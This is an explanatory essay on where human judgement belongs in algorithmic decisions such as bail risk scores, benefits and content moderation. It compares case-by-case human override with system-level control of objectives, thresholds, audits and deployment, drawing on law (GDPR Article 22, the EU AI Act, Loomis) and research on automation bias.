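# Case-by-case human override and system-level human audit of algorithmic decisions

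## Two places for human judgement in algorithmic decisions

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and lenders use algorithms to estimate what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a borrower will default, a patient will self-harm, or a defendant will return to court. In most high-stakes settings, a person still makes the final decision, with access to the estimate. Many of the algorithms are simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and found that most tools now in use rely on older statistical methods such as regression, with little or no machine learning.

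People can control a decision algorithm in two ways. In a case-level override, a person changes or rejects the algorithm's output for one individual. In system-level control, people choose what the algorithm predicts, set the score at which its recommendation changes, decide whether to use it at all, and audit its results over many cases, without deciding individual cases. Many studies have found that people who override statistical predictions make them less accurate. How far that finding applies depends on where in the process a person intervenes, and a person can intervene at several points in a single bail decision.

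### One bail decision, step by step

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may go home before trial. Often the judge requires the defendant to post money bail, and those who cannot pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

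Kentucky is a useful example of the process because the economist Alex Albright has documented each stage of it for the years 2011 to 2013. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that the state's pretrial services agency built its own pretrial risk assessment, a score that estimates the risk of releasing an arrested person before trial. The agency first had to choose the algorithm's objective, meaning the outcome it would predict. It chose pretrial misconduct, which covered both missing a court date and being rearrested. Other objectives were possible. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that several states and many counties use, has separate estimates for failure to appear, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an initiative that trains and advises courts on the tool. These separate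 estimates can distinguish someone likely to forget a hearing from someone likely to commit an assault, while the two can get the same score under Kentucky's objective.

The agency then fitted a regression to the state's own records and turned the result into twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth some points. A pending case adds seven points, a past conviction for escape adds three, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse adds two. Suppose a defendant faces a minor charge while an earlier case is still open (seven points), has a past misdemeanour conviction (two) and has no verified local address (two). A pretrial officer interviews her and adds up eleven points out of 24. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge is told only that her risk is "moderate", not her score.

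Until June 2011, judges could do as they liked with that word, and the officer did not have to mention it. Then the state legislature, which wanted to cut the cost of its jails, passed a law recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. This made 14 points the threshold at which a defendant no longer came with any recommendation. The imaginary defendant, with 11 points, would be recommended for release without money bail.

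The officer phones a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decides in a few minutes. A judge who disagrees with the recommendation has to give a reason, but Albright reports that a couple of words such as "flight risk" would be enough. Months later, the courts know which released defendants returned to court and which the police rearrested. Analysts can then run an aggregate audit, a check of error rates, group differences or outcomes over many decisions. One common form is the validation study, which tests whether higher scores go with more misconduct. Officials can then keep, change or drop the tool. Kentucky used this version of its checklist only until the middle of 2013, and APPR now lists the state among those that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment.

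| Step | Who acts in Kentucky | Whom a change affects | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome to predict | Pretrial services agency | Every later defendant | System-level |
| Choose questions and points | Pretrial services agency | Every later defendant | System-level |
| Interview, verify facts, add up | Pretrial officer | One defendant | Case-level, but no override |
| Set the threshold | Legislature | Everyone scoring between the old and new thresholds | System-level |
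| Set bail | Judge | One defendant | Case-level override, if the judge departs from the recommendation |
| Audit outcomes | Analysts and researchers | Nobody, until officials act on the findings | System-level |
| Keep, change or withdraw the tool | Courts and legislature | Every later defendant | System-level |

The officer's row is awkward because an officer can change the outcome without overriding anything. If the officer decides that an address does not count as verified, the score moves by two points, which can be enough to cross the threshold.

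### What "human oversight" usually means

Much of the policy literature uses "human oversight" only for the judge's row. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, defines it as "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision", and gives the example of a judge deciding whether to follow a pretrial score. Green explicitly excludes more democratic ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. The definition also leaves out the choice of objective, the threshold, the audit and the deployment decision, meaning the decision to adopt, keep, change or withdraw the tool. Green uses the narrow definition to isolate the practice being criticised, but does not object to these other forms of control and proposes an institutional alternative built on them.

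In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly define a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They add in a footnote that this definition is problematic, but that they use it because most regulators think that way. So when either work concludes that human oversight tends to fail, the conclusion is mostly about people handling individual cases. A reader who takes "human oversight" in its everyday sense will think the conclusion is much broader than it is.

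Other authors have tried to name both kinds of control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, first classify people by their causal role. A person is a gate if no decision comes out until they contribute, as with a Kentucky bail judge, and a switch if the system runs without them but they can step in, as with a caseworker who can halt an automatic cut in benefits. Either can override a single output. Baum and Laux then separate control over one decision from control over the process that produces decisions. They count periodic review and limits set in advance as control over the process, because neither can intervene in a particular decision under way. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make much the same distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. System-level control is somewhat wider than Baum and Laux's control over the process,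 because it includes the original choice of objective, which they count as plain design unless someone can revisit it later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people who set objectives and review aggregate performance as "over the loop", and notes that this arrangement scales well but "sees individual harm late". A system-level audit can cover a hundred thousand bail decisions, but by the time it appears, a defendant whom a judge wrongly detained has already spent that time in jail.

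### From no algorithm to a binding rule

How much room each kind of control has depends on how tightly the algorithm's output binds the decision. Albright sets out a range with four steps:

1. The decision-maker gets no algorithmic information.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction, such as "moderate risk".
3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation, such as "no money bail".
4. A rule built on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

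At step 4 nobody can override the rule in individual cases, so people exercise judgement only in designing the rule and deciding to keep it. At step 2 officials have chosen an objective and a scoring method but no threshold for action, so each judge sets their own. Step 3 combines human control over the rule with human override in individual cases. Kentucky moved from step 2 to step 3 in June 2011 without changing its checklist, and judges then required money bail less often in the cases the recommendation covered.

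The range also helps in interpreting the research. A study that compares an algorithm alone with unaided judges compares step 4 with step 1, but judges make the final decision in nearly every real court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that a tool may predict well without outperforming judges, and may outperform judges without improving their decisions when used as advice. Evidence on overrides has to come from steps 2 and 3, where a person has seen the algorithm's output and can still decide differently.

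### Two judges who disagree with the same tool

A risk score ranks people from lowest risk to highest, but it doesn't determine how many of them to release. In Kentucky about 90 per cent of cases scored low or moderate, yet before the new law judges had waived money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a legislature content with existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4. The actual law set the threshold at 14, and a threshold of 2 would have pushed judges to be harsher than they already were. Where to set the threshold is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, "a normative rather than an empirical matter", because a court that detains people at lower scores will prevent more missed hearings but also jail more people who would have turned up.

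A judge can depart from a tool's recommendations for different reasons. Suppose a tool ranks ten defendants from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 and recommends releasing defendants 1 to 6. Suppose defendants 5, 7, 8 and 10 would miss court if released, though nobody in the courtroom can know this. Judge Ames thinks the county jails too many people and releases defendants 1 to 8. Judge Boyd agrees with releasing six people but thinks the tool's ranking is wrong, and releases 7 and 8 instead of 5 and 6.

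| | Releases | Overrides | Missed court dates | Tool's missed dates at the same number of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1–6 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Judge Ames | 1–8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge Boyd | 1–4, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Ames had the most missed dates of the three, but the tool would have had the same result with its threshold moved up two places. Ames made no error of prediction, but chose to accept more missed hearings so that two more people could go free. Boyd released as many people as the tool did and had twice as many missed dates, so Boyd's predictions were worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use this comparison to study real bail judges. They hold each judge's release rate fixed and ask whether the algorithm would have done better at that rate.

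Boyd might have been right, because judges have private information, meaning facts that are not available to the algorithm. Suppose defendants 7 and 8 had each come to the hearing with a relative who promised to drive them to court, and had then appeared, while 5 and 6 would have missed their dates. Boyd's four overrides would then have improved on the tool. But the same hearing also offers plenty of cues that predict nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention demeanour and the judge's own fatigue.

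The difference affects whether a disagreement should be settled by changing the system or by deciding individual cases. A legislature could resolve Ames's disagreement by moving the threshold, which would leave Ames nothing to override, but no threshold would satisfy Boyd, who disagrees about particular people. A judge may also reject the objective itself, for instance by detaining someone as a punishment, which involves no forecast. The rules forbid this in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges may base release decisions only on the risk of misconduct.

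### Missing outcomes and misplaced trust

The example specifies what all ten defendants would have done if released, but real court records cannot show this for defendants who were detained. Boyd detained defendants 5 and 6, so nobody will ever learn whether they would have returned to court, and a fair comparison with the tool needs that fact. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty. The outcomes in the data exist only because of earlier human decisions, and the people who have outcomes are not a random sample. Using the results of released defendants with similar scores does not fully solve the problem, because the judge may have detained 5 and 6 for a reason that the file does not show.

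Selective labels also hamper system-level control, because validation studies draw on the same records. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, when a released defendant fails to appear or commits a crime. Nothing comparable shows that a detention was needless, and this imbalance may also push judges towards harshness.

Besides making bad overrides, a person can fail to override the algorithm when it is mistaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it: overlooking a problem that the system did not flag, and acting on wrong advice. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort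 or when they viewed AI favourably. A judge with only a few minutes per case is poorly placed to resist automation bias.

The rate of automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0 per cent among people at the United States Military Academy and 3.9 per cent among members of the general public. In both samples, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment measured automation bias only by whether people followed wrong advice, so it did not test whether they miss problems that a system never flags.

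### How far the evidence reaches

Studies of overrides test how well people forecast outcomes for individuals, often in a hurry and after seeing an algorithm's answer. The Kentucky legislators who set the threshold at 14 did not have to guess whether any particular defendant would miss court, so people's poor record at such guesses seems to have little bearing on whether the legislators chose well. But officials can also set a threshold in a panic after one notorious crime, or accept an audit because its headline figure looks reassuring, and their mistakes affect every later defendant. Does the evidence against overrides also weaken the case for leaving objectives, thresholds and audits to humans?

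## The case for a human decision in every case

Some people want a human to decide every case because they think humans forecast better than algorithms, at least in unusual cases. Others argue that the state owes anyone facing jail or the loss of a benefit a judgement on their own circumstances, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes on average. Evidence that overrides reduce accuracy is directly relevant to the claim about unusual cases, but it cannot settle what the state owes people.

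### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, also supplied the best-known argument for setting a formula aside. In the version he gave in a 1957 essay, an equation puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with that figure.

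The equation has no entry for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the cases used to build it. A larger sample might fix that omission, but countless other rare events can keep someone at home, and most are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect. A person doesn't need the estimate, because they know that going to the cinema means getting around and that a broken leg makes this hard. The same reasoning applies in a bail court, where none of the twelve questions on Kentucky's checklist would reveal that a low-scoring defendant has a one-way ticket abroad for the day before the hearing.

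This argument works only under a fairly demanding condition. When the forecast is a yes or a no, an override reverses the answer, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them fall on cases the algorithm got wrong. Suppose an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who overrode cases at random would introduce four errors for every one they corrected. To improve accuracy, the reviewer has to pick out cases in which the algorithm is wrong more than 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent overall. An override based on a broken leg easily meets that standard, but one based on a bad feeling about a defendant probably doesn't.

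Meehl thought cases like the broken leg were rare. He and William Grove explained in 1996 that the example is so persuasive because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, the injury immobilises nearly everybody who has it, and the inference needs no disputed theory. A parole board's impression that a prisoner has matured has none of these advantages. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust had already concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Still, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that a minority of bail judges use private information well.

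Companies that sell risk scores accept the argument too. Green quotes Northpointe, which developed the widely used criminal justice score COMPAS, as advising that "staff should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate.

### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, who researches human-centred computing at Oxford, defends human decisions in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) on the grounds of individual justice, meaning that a decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier cases. A risk score cannot do this because it only describes how other people with the same answers behaved. Adding questions makes the comparison group smaller, but the score still describes a group.

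The grading of school pupils in England in 2020 shows why people want their own case considered. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator used a model that relied partly on each school's past results. A strong pupil at a weak school could get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly. Students protested, and within days the government abandoned the grades. Some of the grades were surely inaccurate, but a more accurate model would not have fully answered the complaint that a pupil's own work had counted for too little.

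Critics reply that people generalise as well. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer made this point in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A judge who goes easy on a defendant for having a steady job is relying on a belief about people with steady jobs. If every judgement about an individual draws on past cases, then a human decision also relies on generalisation, and the judge's generalisations are harder to inspect than the algorithm's.

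I think this reply succeeds against the claim that people can judge without generalising, but a weaker claim survives it.

A person can notice that a fact does not have its usual meaning in the case at hand. A missed court date normally suggests unreliability, but not if the defendant was in hospital that morning. Green similarly argues that algorithms follow rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances.

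According to Green, Binns's claim covers decisions that call for ethical and contextual analysis. Sentencing is a clear example because a judge has to decide how much blame an offender deserves, and no later event will show whether the answer was correct. The claim is weaker when the rules limit a bail judge to predicting misconduct.

Individual justice also makes decisions less consistent. Green draws on Michael Lipsky, who studied what he called street-level bureaucrats, such as police officers and social workers. They must treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to each person's situation, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. The more freedom a judge has to consider a defendant's circumstances, the more the outcome depends on which judge the defendant gets.

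### A way to object, and someone who answers

In American law, due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation can remove both. A family may learn only that its food assistance has stopped, and the caseworker who takes the call may be unable to say why. Citron gives the example of Colorado, where programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Claimants would have had some protection against such errors if they could have objected to someone with the power to act.

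This argument does not require a human decision in every case. An agency could automate the initial decision and offer human review to anyone who objects. Green finds that arrangement weak because it puts the burden on people to seek review after they have been harmed, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Citron's own remedies included audit trails and software testing, which are forms of system-level control.

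A related argument is that somebody should answer for the decision. Unlike an algorithm, a named judge can explain a detention, face an appeal and, in many American states, be removed by voters. But judges can answer only for what they control. Green warns that human oversight lets agencies and vendors push responsibility for a faulty algorithm onto front-line staff who did not choose it. A caseworker can reasonably answer for ignoring a letter in the file, but not for an objective that somebody else chose for the algorithm years earlier.

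### How the law adopted the idea

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Many of the restrictions are modelled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

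The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped these changes. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies.

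Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further for the most serious federal decisions. In the 2021 text that Green quotes, decisions likely to have a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human". That text allowed agencies to make lower-impact decisions without direct human involvement. The government revised the directive in 2023.

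American courts reached a similar position through sentencing appeals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. He argued, among other things, that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It accepted that letting a score determine a sentence would raise a due process problem, but held that judges could consider a score if they used discretion with "each individual defendant". It also barred them from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long, and required presentence reports to carry a warning about the tool's limits. The Indiana Supreme Court had relied on judges' discretion in much the same way in 2010.

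Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. The current text, as amended up to July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The article requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to decide each case. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

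None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

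### What accuracy data can refute

| Argument for a human decision | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People spot exceptions that the algorithm misses | Overrides that make forecasts worse on average |
| The state owes people individual consideration | A moral argument that it does not |
| People need a way to object | A procedure that lets them object just as well without a human decision in every case |
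| Somebody must answer for the decision | A better way to hold somebody responsible |

Only the claim in the top row depends on accuracy. Even if reviewers made forecasts worse in every court, a defendant could still be entitled to a hearing, just as a guilty defendant is entitled to a trial. Accuracy data can show the harm this entitlement causes, such as needless detentions, and a legislature may decide that the harm is too great, but that would be a judgement about competing values.

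Officials often mix the two kinds of claim. Green quotes the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse. The department said the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Researchers can test this claim about outcomes. Article 14 of the AI Act also gives human oversight a practical purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If overseers increase those risks, the article fails at its stated purpose. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to challenge with evidence about outcomes because it grants a right to the person affected.

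The rights claim also supports some overrides more strongly than others. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants. A defendant whom the tool recommended releasing gains little from individual consideration if the judge orders detention. Defenders can answer that the state owes people consideration whatever the outcome. But if the right exists for the defendant's benefit, it gives stronger support to overrides in the defendant's favour, and a court could allow those while applying a stricter test to overrides that lead to detention.

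### The rubber stamp

A reviewer who approves the algorithm's output without reading the file doesn't give anyone individual consideration. Green argues that laws like Article 22 may even encourage this, because on a literal reading the restriction doesn't apply if a human is even nominally involved. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) calls the result "procedural theater".

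European authorities have tried to close the loophole. Data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator said that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a person has merely "rubber-stamped". The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan, even if the lender has the formal power to decide otherwise.

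According to Green, for oversight to be meaningful, policies expect reviewers to have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output. But none of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely enough to tell whether a given review qualifies.

The objection that human reviewers merely rubber-stamp algorithmic decisions defeats any rule that requires only a human presence. It leaves the right to individual consideration intact, since a person whose file nobody read has a complaint because somebody should have read it. But an agency that justifies its reviewers by appeal to individual justice has to show, with evidence, that they consider individuals.

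The override rate is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers think. A reviewer who agrees with the algorithm in 98 per cent of cases may have considered each one carefully, while one who overrides it in a fifth of cases may be acting on mood. A better measure would be to insert test files containing the equivalent of a broken leg and count how many reviewers notice. Spatola recommends a similar test of whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. In Spatola's research, assistance that gave people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and that reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

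Considering each case properly also takes time, which is often what an agency hoped to save by buying the algorithm. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and a proper reading of each file takes 20 minutes. The agency would need about 33,000 hours of reading a year, or roughly 20 full-time reviewers. With only two reviewers, it could spend about two minutes on each file. People can't tell from a decision letter how carefully their file was read, so somebody has to check staffing, reading time and test results across many cases to find out whether people are getting the consideration they have a right to.

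## The case for human control of the system as a whole

Many people who distrust case-level override still want humans to keep control of the system as a whole. The managerial argument for this is that people are good at designing and auditing algorithms, and that decisions improve when people leave individual forecasts to a formula. The democratic argument is that the public should have a say in which algorithms the state uses on it, and that the leaders who adopt an algorithm should answer for the results.

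The managerial and democratic arguments can support opposite conclusions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, under pressure from the community. People then made the choices instead, and found defective pipes far less often. On the managerial view, this was a mistake. Someone who holds the democratic view may regret the result and still think the city was entitled to make the decision.

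### Experts choose the variables, a formula adds them up

The managerial argument grew out of the research that followed Meehl's 1954 book. If formulas forecast better than clinicians, what should the clinicians do? Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, answered that they should choose what goes into the formula. A linear model gives each person a score:

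score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Each z is one predictor, such as a test result, converted to a common scale, and the matching w is its weight. A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in past data. In an improper one, the weights are set some other way, such as by an expert's guess or by making them all equal.

Dawes compared an admissions committee's ratings with statistical models as predictors of how well graduate students did in the University of Oregon's psychology department. The faculty rated 111 students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The committee's earlier ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's. A proper model, with weights fitted to data, reached 0.38 using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The same three predictors with equal weights reached 0.48.

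The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. Only 23 of the students had committee ratings on a comparable scale, and the committee had already judged all of them good enough to admit, which narrows the range of its ratings and tends to lower their correlation with anything else. But equal weights beat the average human judge in all five studies that Dawes tabulated, including this one.

Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking. Take two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the weights, yet their correlation is 0.80 (a covariance of 4 divided by a variance of 5). The ranking therefore depends mostly on which predictors are chosen and whether each raises or lowers the score. Dawes thought experts were good at making these choices, and "much better at selecting and coding information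 than they are at integrating it".

He cited a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

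Dawes also described a dispute from 1974, when the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, which they said would better stop an armed attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it would cause much worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and recruited ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They arrived at three criteria: how well it stops someone from firing back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that scored better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it.

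The evidence for this division of labour is uneven. The Oregon and Hodgkin's studies show that people can choose and record useful predictors, but not that they choose good objectives, because the researchers had already decided to predict faculty ratings and survival. In Denver, policymakers did choose the aims, but Dawes's evidence of success is that everyone accepted the result, and he gives no figures on later shootings.

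### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Dawes said little about audits, apart from urging clinicians to record their own predictions. Huq gives audits a larger role. He begins by doubting that any decision is "solely" automated, the only kind that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. People choose the type of model, select and label its training data, and adjust it when the results look wrong. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human involvement after the algorithm has classified someone.

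Huq asks why that moment should matter so much, and finds no reason strong enough to support a general right. Accuracy is not such a reason, because American courts require only a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare over many cases, not a correct decision in each one. An algorithm may meet that standard better than a person. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that letting an algorithm decide whom to release could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 to 10 per cent.

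Huq answers the argument from dignity by pointing out that human decisions can be humiliating too. An official may judge a welfare applicant in a hurry, discuss her failings in front of others, or take a dislike to her. He also suggests that frequent audits may guard against automation bias better than relying on the affected individuals, whom he considers too erratic a check.

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, in place of a right to a human decision. The algorithm must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq admits that someone still has to work out what those last three require. His use of "well-calibrated" is broader than that of statisticians, who call a risk score calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent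 of the people given a 30 per cent risk of reoffending do reoffend.

Huq would not use algorithms for decisions that have too little data, decisions with a moral component, or decisions where nobody can measure the outcome that matters. Critics have made the last objection to algorithms that score teachers, arguing that there is no good measure of what a teacher contributes. Huq also concedes that many of the tools governments use today are highly flawed. His proposal therefore depends on audits that can find the flaws, and real audits have a mixed record.

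Governments have mostly favored case-by-case human review. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests the public may eventually demand decisions by AI instead.

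### Twenty appeals to one

Scale changes the argument in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes or promotes. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern such a system, and that lawmakers should focus on decisions made "upstream of any individual case". Many lawmakers instead imagine something like a court, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal, and they try to improve moderation by giving users more notice, reasons and appeals.

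Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that Facebook had probably removed about 300,000 posts since their conversation began. No company can get all of those decisions right, so it has to choose which errors it would rather make. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who were making masks. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more counterfeit masks. The balance between these errors depends on the threshold for removing posts, which a reviewer doesn't change by restoring one volunteer's post.

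Appeals also give a skewed picture of the errors. Facebook's Oversight Board hears appeals against Facebook's moderation decisions. It received about 20 appeals from people whose own posts had been removed for every one from somebody who wanted another person's post taken down. Douek sees no reason to think Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People appeal more about their own posts because they care more about them. A platform that relied on appeals would mostly correct wrongful removals and learn little about the harmful posts it had missed.

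Some problems can't be seen in any single case. Most of the posts in Russia's influence operation around the 2016 American election were unobjectionable on their own, and platforms could detect the operation only by looking at how the accounts worked together.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes Douek's alternative as learning from administrative law, which governs public agencies, instead of from the courtroom. Douek also wants independent checks on what platforms report about their own errors. Without such checks, system-level control would mean that Facebook's executives choose which errors to make and then assess their own choices.

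### Who answers for the algorithm

Green is more concerned with who holds power over the algorithm and who takes the blame when it fails. In his survey of 41 oversight policies, all 20 restrictions on solely automated decisions come from proposed or enacted laws. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern controversial American tools, either criminal justice risk scores or Allegheny County's child welfare algorithm. Agencies, developers and courts seem to appeal to human discretion most when they are defending a disputed algorithm. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic work, so his sample is a better guide to the range of policies than to how common each type is.

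He finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions rarely apply, because a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes settings. Discretion allows people to override the algorithm, but they tend to do it badly. Requirements for meaningful input often assume that explanations will help reviewers, but several experiments have found that explanations increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

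The second flaw is that the promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe to adopt. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He sees the same confusion in *Loomis*, where the court wanted risk scores to improve sentencing but defended the sentence by saying the score had not changed it.

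A duty to override also shifts responsibility down the hierarchy, because it makes the last person to handle the case look responsible for the error. Green's main example is an arrest in Detroit that became public in 2020. A facial recognition system wrongly matched a Black man to a suspect, and the police arrested him based on the match alone. It was the first known case of its kind in the United States.

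The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The city has the largest share of Black residents of any American city, and the department had adopted the system despite opposition and despite evidence that such technology was less accurate on Black faces.

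The chief was right that the investigation was poor. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, a match is at most a lead, and the detective should have looked for other evidence. Green accepts that front-line staff deserve some blame in such cases. But a chief who knows the error rate is relying on officers to reject 24 matches for every one they accept, and should have evidence that they can do this. There was reason to doubt it, because police using live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

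One arrest cannot show how often leaders escape blame in this way. But Green argues that even if officers were good at checking matches, the policy would draw attention away from the people who chose the system. More accurate facial recognition would also not resolve the objection that the police should not be watching the public in this way at all.

### Permission before use

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. First, before using an algorithm, an agency must justify it in a written report, explaining why an algorithm suits the decision and giving evidence that any proposed human oversight works. Second, the agency must publish the report and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state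 and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

The justification starts with whether the use should be allowed at all. Green supports banning some uses, including facial recognition by the police, and thinks neither better accuracy nor better oversight could make them acceptable. For other uses, the agency should consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, predicts something that people can measure properly, and is open to inspection, with a higher standard when the stakes are higher.

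| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited human supervision | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

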